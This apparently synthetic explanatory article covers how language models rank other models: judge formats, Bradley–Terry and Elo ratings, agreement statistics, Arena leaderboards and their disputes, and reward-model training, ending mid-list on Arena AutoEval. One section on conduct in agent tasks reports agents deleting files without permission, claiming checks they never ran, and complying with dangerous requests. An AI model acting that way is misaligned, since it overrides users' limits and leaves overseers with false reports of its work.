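# Ranking Foundation Models: How Language Models Are Trained and Tested to Rank Other Models

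## What it means for one model to rank others

A ranker is a language model that orders several answers to the same prompt, or the models that wrote them, by quality. It may be an ordinary chatbot instructed to rank, or a model that only ranks. Developers use rankers to choose between versions of a model they are building, to place new models on a leaderboard before anyone has voted on them, and to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well.

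Suppose a laboratory has ten versions of a model and must pick one this afternoon. The usual standard is human preference, measured by showing people two answers and asking which is better, thousands of times. Because these votes are expensive and slow to collect, *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as less practical early in development. The laboratory instead uses a judge, a language model that reads the answers and says which is better. Engineers run all ten versions on 500 prompts. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and the engineers submit each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because judges often favor an answer for its position. That makes 45,000 verdicts. *JudgeArena* reports prices from $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand verdicts across ten judge set-ups, so the total would be about $11 to $187. The laboratory has a ranking by evening, but it is much harder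 to establish whether users would have ranked the versions the same way.

### Three jobs under one name

People use the word "ranking" for three different jobs, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

Ordering answers is the narrowest form of ranking. The judge sees one prompt and the ten answers to it, which together contain all the information needed to sort the answers.

Ranking models takes many prompts. The laboratory combines the verdicts from all 500 prompts into a single ranking of the versions, called a leaderboard. Version 7 may write the worst answer to one prompt and still rank first overall.

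In prediction, the ranker gets a prompt and a list of models and names the one it expects to do best, before any of them has answered. This is useful because an average score hides how models differ from one kind of prompt to another. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, requests about the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of prompts, so a model that excels at SQL gains almost nothing in the overall table. A stable SQL leaderboard would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that collecting them would take about a million votes in total. The paper instead trains a language model to read a prompt and return a leaderboard for that prompt. The obvious use is routing, the practice of choosing a model for each prompt as it arrives.

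The term "ranking foundation model" comes from *IRanker* (Feng, Hua and colleagues, 2025). A foundation model is a general model that serves many tasks, so *IRanker* defines ranking broadly, as ordering a set of candidates for a given query. The candidates can be films for a viewer, passages for a search, or ten language models for a prompt. When it ranks language models, the ranker is given their names or descriptions but none of their answers, so it has to predict how well they will perform. The term would better fit a model that also ranked answers and built leaderboards.

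### One answer, two answers, a whole list

Judges work in one of three formats. *From XAI to Stories* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations, gives the standard definitions. Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Version A is "Six minutes, then cold water." Version B is "Twelve minutes." Version C is "Until it is done."

- **Pointwise:** the judge reads one answer alone and scores it. A gets 9 out of 10, and in separate readings B gets 2 and C gets 3.
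- **Pairwise:** the judge reads A and B side by side and picks A.
- **Listwise:** the judge reads all three at once and returns A, C, B.

For one prompt and ten answers, pointwise judging takes ten judgments, pairwise takes 45 (90 with the order swapped) and listwise takes one. With pointwise judging, adding an eleventh answer requires only one more score. But two good answers can both get a 9, and one rater may give a 7 where another gives an 8. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes for their site because they saw little hope of getting a crowd of strangers to use the same grading scale. Pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A list cannot be circular, but ten answers have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Feng and colleagues found that language models writing out a whole order often drop candidates or add new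 ones.

A judge can also combine these formats. JudgeArena's default judge reads two answers together but scores each from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability. Scores of 8 and 6 become a 65% chance that the first answer is better, which keeps some of the information that a verdict of "first answer wins" loses.

### From wins to ratings

Pairwise judging leaves the laboratory with a heap of wins and losses. The common way to turn them into a leaderboard is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor i one number, a strength θᵢ, and sets the chance of a win by the difference between two strengths:

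P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. The same formula supplies the training loss for many reward models, which score a single answer.

A small case can be done by hand. Three models play 30 battles in each pairing, with no ties:

| Battle | Recorded wins | Wins predicted by the fit |
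|---|---|---|
| A against B | 22–8 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 22–8 | 24–6 |
| B against C | 22–8 | 20–10 |

A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. The arithmetic is easier with s = e^θ in place of θ, because the chance that i beats j is then sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). At the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. The fitting procedure starts with strength s = 1 for all three models and repeatedly replaces each model's s with its wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent's term in that sum is the number of battles between the two models divided by their combined strength. The first round gives A a strength of 44 / (30/2 + 30/2) = 1.47, while B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.53. The second round gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46, and further rounds converge to the ratio 4:2:1. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A's predicted wins are 30 × 4/6 = 20 against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against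 C, which add up to its recorded 44.

All three pairings ended 22–8, yet the fit places A twice as far from C as from B. B's wins over C count as indirect evidence about A, because a model that beats B should beat C by more if B also beats C. A's margin over C was no larger, so the fit spreads the discrepancy across the three pairings. Indirect evidence lets a leaderboard compare models that were never paired, but using it this way assumes that one number per model is enough. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all by 22–8, every model would have 30 wins and the fit would give them equal scores, which would not show the cycle.

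Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, which takes its name from the chess rating system. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, give the usual conversion:

Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

With B at θ = 0, A has θ = ln 2 = 0.69 and C has −0.69, so the ratings are 1620, 1500 and 1380. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to all three would change no prediction. For the same reason, a rating of 1500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1500 on another. The fit counts a tie as half a win for each model.

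The chess system instead moves the two players' ratings after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed step size, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Chatbot Arena began with this method, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it is better for statistical estimation. The site, now called Arena, still uses Bradley–Terry. In battles that grow out of an ordinary chat, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier turns. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May the site added a term to the fit to correct for each bias. The company published the fitting code in an open-source package when it was called LMArena.

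### What a lead is worth

On the Elo scale, a model that leads another by D points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their battles. A 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%, while a 10-point lead means 51.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 50%.

After n direct votes between two closely matched models, the share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A 10-point lead corresponds to a true win share of 51.44%. For an interval centered on that share to exclude 50%, it must extend less than 1.44 percentage points to either side, which takes roughly 4,600 votes. A 100-point lead takes only about 50. Even with 4,600 votes, the test would miss a true 10-point lead about half the time, and detecting it four times in five would take about twice as many votes.

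Leads on real leaderboards are often this small. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard at Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. The first model was 7 points ahead of the second, and the top ten were within 26 points of each other, so the formula predicts that the first model would win less than 54% of its battles against the tenth.

Each rating on such a board pools votes against many opponents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of a rating is about 400/√N points after N comparisons. This can be checked against the weekly figures in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's rankings. In early September, Claude Fable 5 was rated 1507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1505 ± 4 on 72,099. The rule predicts 95% margins of about 4.8 and 2.9, so it is close for the first model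 but too small for the second. The 2-point lead is well within the error, as the report also notes.

This is a problem for the laboratory with ten versions, because versions of one model may well differ by 10 points or less. If the laboratory has enough different prompts, it can get 4,600 verdicts from a judge for between $1 and $19. Those verdicts would measure the judge's preference precisely, but the laboratory could not tell from them, or from any number of further verdicts, how far that preference differs from users' preference.

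### Measuring agreement

Checking a ranker means comparing its output with a reference, usually human votes. The comparison can cover individual verdicts, the order of the models, or the gaps between their scores.

**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings pair by pair. It subtracts the number of pairs the rankings place in opposite orders from the number they place in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and fully reversed ones score −1. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine models with the ranking from human votes. Nine models make 36 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/36. Two judges scored 0.889 (2 reversed pairs each), two scored 0.667 (6 each) and one scored 0.167 (15). A random ranking would reverse 18 pairs on average, so the last judge did little better than chance.

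When a ranking contains ties, researchers use a variant of tau called tau-b. The benchmark paper *DV-World* (2026) gives a formula with the same numerator as tau. The denominator is found by multiplying the number of untied pairs in one ranking by the number in the other, then taking the square root. If the reference order is A, B, C and the ranker puts A first and ties B and C, two pairs agree and none disagree, so tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

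**Spearman correlation** uses the difference d between each model's positions in the two rankings. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Suppose the reference order is A, B, C, D, and one ranker returns B, A, D, C while another returns C, A, B, D. Each reverses two of the six pairs, so both have a tau of 0.33. Their Spearman correlations are 0.6 and 0.4. The second is lower because that ranker moves C by two places, and squaring gives larger differences more weight.

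**Cohen's kappa** applies to single verdicts and corrects for agreement by luck. If two raters agree on a share p of battles and chance alone would produce a share c, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Suppose a judge and a human each choose the first answer half the time and agree on 70 battles out of 100. Chance would give 50, so kappa is 0.4. Now suppose both choose the first answer 90 times out of 100 and agree on 82. Chance gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is zero, despite the higher raw agreement. The difference is large in practice too. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matches 84.9% of the reference verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, with a kappa of only 0.511. (The raw figure leaves out ties, so luck may not explain the whole drop.)

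A judge with a modest kappa can still produce a leaderboard in the right order. If users prefer version A to version B in 60% of battles, A leads by 70 points. A judge that reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random still gives A 54% of the wins, which preserves the order but shrinks the lead to 28 points. If another judge also reverses 30% of the verdicts, but always in B's favour, A wins only 30% of battles and the order flips. The ranking therefore depends on how a judge's errors are distributed between the models, as well as on how often it agrees with users.

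This is why the three comparisons can give different results. One of the judges with a tau of 0.889 in Han and Kim's study had a kappa of just 0.302. Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on 55 models and found Spearman correlations with the human leaderboard between 0.868 and 0.976, but the judges' ratings differed from the human ratings by 27 to 63 Elo points on average. The judges' ratings put the models too far apart, whereas random errors would have put them too close together.

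**Mean reciprocal rank** suits prediction, where often only the best candidate matters. It is the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the position at which the ranker put the correct model. If the correct model comes first, second and fourth on three prompts, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Feng and colleagues use this measure for routing among ten models, where a random order scores 0.29 on average.

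## Choosing the ordering the ranker should reproduce

Language models have no agreed true order for a ranker to learn. In the first week of September 2026, according to IT之家, Claude Fable 5 came first on Arena's text leaderboard and eighth on its leaderboard for front-end web development. Both positions are valid because voters were comparing different kinds of work. Anyone who builds a ranker must therefore choose a reference ordering, the ranking treated as correct in training and testing. The usual candidates are crowd votes, expert grades, accuracy on questions with known answers, quality weighed against cost, and behavior in agent tasks, where a model does a job using tools such as a command line.

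### Votes, grades and answer keys

Crowd votes cover whatever people ask, including requests for poems or advice that have no correct answer. The voters are real users, but their expertise is unknown, and few will check a date or a legal citation before voting.

Experts are more likely to catch such errors. For MT-Bench, expert annotators compared answers to questions designed to separate models on skills such as mathematics and writing. But expert-graded data is limited. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed expert-graded data with only 3,355 verdicts on six models. Experts may also value things that ordinary users don't.

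Accuracy on checkable questions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and anyone can recompute it. But many questions people ask have no answer key, and the best models score close together near the top of the scale. If two models score 94% and 95% on 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test can't reliably order them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes progress outpacing the evaluations and a shrinking gap between top models.

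### Correcting votes for false claims

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its software samples battles, splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. The age of the US president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against verified annotations. If p̄_A and p̄_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, the factual result of the battle is

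y = σ((p̄_A − p̄_B) / T)

This is a number between 0 and 1 that works like a vote for A. The constant T gives these results the same variance as the human votes. Arena then finds the one set of strengths that minimizes

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

plus a small penalty on large strengths. Each L is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the default weight w is 25%.

Suppose the leaderboard has two models, voters prefer A in 55% of battles, and A's average factual result is 0.40. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit gives A a win rate of 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%. A's lead shrinks from 35 rating points to 9, and B would overtake it if w, the weight on factual results, were more than a third.

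When only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, Arena scores the factual battle as a tie if those claims are true overall and as a loss for that answer if they are false. A model therefore never loses a factual battle by avoiding checkable claims, and only the votes can penalize it for being unhelpful.

The adjustment changes the order. Arena checked about 130,000 text battles and found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and factual scores. Most of the models voters like best lose points as w rises. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or hold steady, Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 drops heavily. That model was tenth on the ordinary text board in early September, only 3 points above twelfth place, so a heavy drop would move it down many places. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*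 (2026) explains that the default leaderboard still uses votes without this correction and that visitors have to select factuality.

A builder who adopts this reference also adopts two of Arena's choices. The first is to use truth labels from AI agents, which means the new ranker would partly copy another AI system's judgments. The second is the 25% weight, which cannot be verified with data because it is a judgment about how much a false claim should matter.

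### Quality against cost

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) rates 69 entries, each a model at a particular effort setting, and gives the median cost per task for most of them. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points at $33.11 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,380 at $8.60, and Gemini 4 Carbon, in seventh place, had 1,291 at $2.17.

Arena also marks the Pareto frontier, the entries for which no alternative is both better and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra is off the frontier because it scores 1,279 at $13.43, worse than Gemini 4 Carbon on both counts. Fifteen entries are on the frontier, but it doesn't rank them. To produce a single order, the builder has to decide how many points to deduct for each dollar. At 4 points per dollar, Fable 5.2 stays first. At 10, Opus 5.5 leads, and at 20, Gemini 4 Carbon does.

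A ranking by quality depends on which signals the builder counts. The index draws on several, including task completion and users' praise or complaints. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1,346, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334. Fable's lead over Opus shrinks from 107 points to 4.

### Conduct in agent tasks

An agent can finish a job and still do something its user didn't want. Arena's Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The failures it reports include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that were never run. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. On the November coding index, GPT-6.1 Sol is no higher than 13th and Grok 4.7 is outside the top 15. The order seems to differ between the two indexes, although newer models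 had joined by November.

Serious failures may be rare, which makes it hard to rank models by them. If 90,000 sessions are split evenly, each model gets about 3,300. For a model that misbehaves in 1% of its sessions, the 95% margin on that rate is about 0.3 percentage points, so the model would be hard to distinguish from one that misbehaves in 1.3%.

Arena's agent safety ranking avoids this problem by provoking the failures. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported on the ranking on 4 December 2026. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. A separate model graded whether the agent had actually helped. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with individual rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

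Over five attempts at the same request, MiniMax's rate rises to 68.3%. If every run had an independent 44.2% risk, the rate would be about 95%, so the model must consistently refuse some requests and consistently grant others. In 29.5% of cases a model refused only after taking an action, which a judge reading just the final message would miss. The grading may also make weak models look safer than they are, because it counts an agent that tries to help with an attack and fails as not having helped. A model that refuses everything would rank first, so a builder needs to pair this reference ordering with a measure of usefulness.

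### How firm the Arena order is

Arena's vote-based leaderboard is the most widely used reference ordering. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards and had over 10 million monthly users. Even so, only 7 points separated first and second place on the text leaderboard in November.

The total doesn't show how few votes some models have. In IT之家's September figures, Claude Fable 5.1 was third with a rating of 1504 ± 11 from 2,906 votes. That interval, 1493 to 1515, contains the ratings of every top-ten model except the tenth, so a ranker that put Claude Fable 5.1 ninth might be just as correct as the leaderboard.

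Huang and colleagues tested this fragility by looking for the fewest votes that could be deleted to change the top-ranked model. Trying every subset is impossible, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings exactly. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top-ranked model.

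| Data | Who judged | Votes deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Crowd | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Crowd | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Crowd | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Crowd | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

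On Chatbot Arena, deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. The two votes that decided first place were losses by one version of GPT-4 to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these affect ratings more than other losses because a loss pulls a rating down in proportion to the win probability the fit had predicted. The pull is 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model and 0.91 for a loss to one rated 400 points lower.

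This is a worst case, and deleting two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Huang and colleagues found similar sensitivity in basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Deleting a small share of votes can still change the leader on today's larger boards. In early September, the text leader had 27,189 votes and a 2-point lead, and by a rough calculation, deleting about 160 of its wins would have erased that lead.

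MT-Bench's rankings were much more robust than those of the crowd arenas, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and careful questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench's rankings also held up far better when a language model was the judge. MT-Bench compares only six models, and wider gaps between them would also make its rankings more robust. Replacing human judges with a language model did not make rankings consistently more or less fragile.

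The check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. A builder can run it before training and treat two models as tied if a handful of votes would reverse their order. The ranker is then not penalized for putting either one first.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

Deleted votes are a matter of noise, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard was also biased. The study examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Models also received unequal exposure. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues also counted 205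 models that had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models named 47.

Arena disputed much of this:

| Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 10 private variants can add about 100 points. | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality. Fifty tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and new votes remove the gain. |
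| Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four models between them. | The confidence intervals overlap, so this is ordinary noise. |
| An unstated policy favored a few companies. | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any provider could submit variants, subject to capacity. |
| Fully open-source models received only about 9% of the data. | Open models received 40.9%, once open-weight models such as Llama are included. |
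| Arena appeared to show large companies' models more often. | It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. | The test was Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge and no human votes. |

Arena's 11-point figure is about right for variants of equal quality. In the September rankings, a model with 3,240 votes had a margin of ±10, or a standard error of about 5. The best of 50 equal variants should score about 2.25 standard errors above their average, or 11 points. At first that bonus is larger than the 7 points that separated first from second in November, but it falls below 7 after about 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000. The difference between the identical copies was also noise, and a company that could hide the lower score would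 have benefited from it.

When the variants really differ, part of the gain lasts, because later voters also like the chosen one. Arena sees this selection as helping companies find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as fitting models to Arena's voters. Llama 4 showed how far this fitting can go. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version separately.

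The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attributed 29.7% of the data to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The experiment shows that training on Arena's prompts helps models on a similar test, though Arena is right that it did not measure human votes. Companies that host their own models receive every prompt Arena sends to those models.

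Arena promised to disclose that every provider may test several variants and to mark retired models. It also promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. It did not agree to publish every variant's score, which was Singh and colleagues' first recommendation. Arena's help page still describes a process in which companies test variants under codenames and only the released model's score goes on the public board.

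Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, and that business reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred for one prompt, but not why or by how much. A narrow preference for a friendlier tone therefore counts as much as the rejection of a dangerous error. A single vote also doesn't show whether the voter was careless. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to assess the two decisive votes, and it labeled them atypical, but the voters may have had good reasons. If a builder deletes every vote the judge model labels atypical, the ranking will reflect that model's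 assessments instead of the voters' preferences.

Ties lose even more information. Two excellent answers can tie, and so can two useless ones, and the fit treats both results identically. A ranker trained only on such results can't learn whether either answer was worth sending. Ties also shrink the gaps between models. If A wins 60% of the battles that have a winner, it leads B by 70 points. If prompts that are easy for both models then add as many ties as there were decisive battles, A's share falls to 55% and its lead to 35 points, although neither model has changed. Some analysts drop ties altogether, which restores the 70 points but discards the evidence that the models are often equally good.

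Voters' tastes can also drift, but a fit that pools several years of votes treats them as constant. Suppose voters liked long answers in 2024 and prefer short ones in 2026. A long-winded model beat an opponent 60% of the time in 2024 and was then retired, and a concise model beats the same opponent 60% of the time in 2026. The fit gives both models the same rating, although voters in 2026 would prefer the concise one. Retirement makes this worse because a retired model gets no new votes that could correct its rating.

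### What to write down before training

Before training starts, the builder should write down whose preferences the ranker is meant to reproduce, on which prompts, and over what period. The laboratory with ten versions of a model might choose the votes of its paying customers on prompts drawn at random from their coding sessions between September and November 2026. The builder should also write down how to count ties, how much weight to give false claims and cost, and which kinds of conduct disqualify a model.

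The builder should name one Arena board on one date as the target, because "the Arena ranking" is too vague. Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards since April 2026, which makes this possible. The tasks behind a board may differ greatly from the builder's own traffic. In one week of Arena's agent tasks, for example, code writing made up 17.5% and document creation 9.1%. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the company releases only a fraction of its data, so a ranker trained on the public votes learns from a different sample than the one behind the live board. The builder should also leave out the automatic scores that Arena introduced in July for models still waiting for votes, because a ranker trained on them will learn to imitate the older ranker that produced them.

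## Training a model to score one answer at a time

The simplest ranker to train on preference data is a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. Developers first built reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores can also rank answers and, over many prompts, the models that wrote them.

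Small chatbots do badly when a developer simply asks them to score an answer. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models of at most 8 billion parameters by having them rate answers one at a time. The prompts came from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark with four answers per prompt. On average, the models picked the right answer 17.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

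### From a language model to a score

A language model converts its input text into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, giving a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard design.

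The model processes text from left to right, so it has the whole answer only at the last token. The usual method keeps the score at that token and discards the outputs at all earlier ones, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains. Scoring takes one pass through the network because the model generates no text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally perform better on unfamiliar material.

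The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from people, an automatic correctness check, or another language model.

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A leaderboard gives each language model one strength θ. A reward model puts r(x, y) in its place, so the strength belongs to a single answer, and the network can compute it for answers nobody has voted on:

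P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Training looks for the network weights that make the product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

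The S-shaped curve σ is an assumption too. Suppose a voter's impression of each answer is its score plus random noise, and the voter picks the answer that made the better impression. The formula is exact if the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a broader model that gives each answer a distribution of possible scores, and proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of it.

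### One pair right, one pair wrong

In the boiled egg example, the voter chose "Six minutes, then cold water" over "Twelve minutes." If d is the chosen score minus the rejected score, the derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, both in proportion to 1 − σ(d).

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap d | Predicted chance of this vote | Loss | Push |
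|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 11.9% | 2.127 | 0.881 |

The wrongly ordered pair gets a push about seven times as strong as the correctly ordered one. If training moved the scores directly, with a step size of 1, the wrong pair's scores would go from −0.5 and 1.5 to 0.38 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap. Real training changes the network's weights instead, which also moves the scores of similar answers. This is how the model learns to score new ones.

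By the formula, the push is about 0.5 when the two scores are similar and approaches 1 when the model is confidently wrong, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as largest when the scores are similar. So if a voter hits the wrong button on an easy pair, a reward model that had the pair right gets a push of nearly full strength in the wrong direction.

### Scores compare answers to the same prompt

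Adding 100 to both egg scores leaves the gap at 2 and the loss at 0.127. Adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either, because every training pair compares answers to the same prompt. So the loss does not determine whether an egg answer that scores 1.5 is better than a sonnet that scores 0.9, and it gives no basis for a fixed pass mark across all prompts.

Average scores can therefore be used to compare models if every model answered the same prompts, because each prompt's constant then affects every average equally. If version A answered coding questions and version B answered cooking questions, the entire difference between their averages could come from the constants. *CHARM* (2025) averaged scores from five reward models on AlpacaEval, a shared set of instructions. Models with higher Arena ratings tended to have higher averages, but the reward models systematically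 overrated certain models, a bias that shared prompts don't remove.

Within one prompt, a gap of 1 between two answers' scores predicts that 73% of voters will prefer the higher-scored answer, which corresponds to 174 points on the Elo scale. Gaps add up, so if the model predicts that A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, it must also predict that A beats C at 4 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the choice axiom behind this rule fails in places in Arena's data. A larger network would not fix this, because any model that gives each answer one number and feeds the gap into σ obeys the rule.

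### Ties and degrees of preference

The loss described so far requires a winner, but many battles end in a tie. Arena publishes its text leaderboard with and without tied votes. For the top eight models, leaving out ties removes 23% to 26% of the votes and widens the gap between first and eighth from 25 points to 31.

The simplest way to keep ties is a label t between 0 and 1, the share of the vote that goes to answer A:

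loss = −[t log σ(d) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(d))]

where d is now A's score minus B's. With t = 1 this is the ordinary loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses such labels to combine several raters. If seven of ten raters prefer A, then t = 0.7, and the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. At a gap of 2, training would pull the scores back together. A plain "A wins" label would keep pushing them apart however large the gap became.

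A tie gets t = 0.5. That works, but ten ties then have exactly the same effect as five wins for each side, and the model can't predict how often people will call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older statistical models that make the tie a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, A wins with probability σ(d − δ), B wins with probability σ(−d − δ), and the remainder is the chance of a tie. In the Davidson model, the three outcomes have weights of e^(d/2) for A, e^(−d/2) for B and ν for a tie, and dividing each weight by their sum gives its probability. The constants δ and ν control how common ties are. Setting both so that equal answers tie 25% of the time gives δ = 0.51 and ν = 0.67:

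| Model and gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, gap 0 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Rao–Kupper, gap 2 | 81.6% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Davidson, gap 2 | 72.4% | 17.8% | 9.8% |

The loss is again the negative log of the probability of the recorded outcome, so a tie pulls the two scores together. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from modeling ties this way, but left tests on human-labeled ties to future work.

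These methods depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, so they still can't tell a tie between good answers from a tie between bad ones. Arena's voters can mark a battle "both bad", but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes those votes from its analysis. To learn from them, a builder would have to train a second output for absolute quality.

To distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, builders can put a margin m into the loss, which becomes −log σ(d − m). Suppose m is 0 for "slightly better" and 1 for "much better". At a gap of 2, the push for a "much better" pair is 0.269 instead of 0.119, so training goes on widening the gap. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a reward model has to learn this distance between answers as well as their order. Ordinary votes don't record how strong a preference is, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*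 (2025) gets the margins from additional comparisons of which of two preferences is stronger.

### Arena AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a leaderboard score in less than an hour, before people have voted on it. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, an unreleased model normally needs at least 1,000 votes before its rating is stable. The site labels the early score "AutoEval" until there are enough human votes to check it.

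Underneath is a reward model of the kind described above. It scores one answer at a time, and Arena trained it on millions of pairwise votes. To rate a new model, Arena goes through four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from live battles, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
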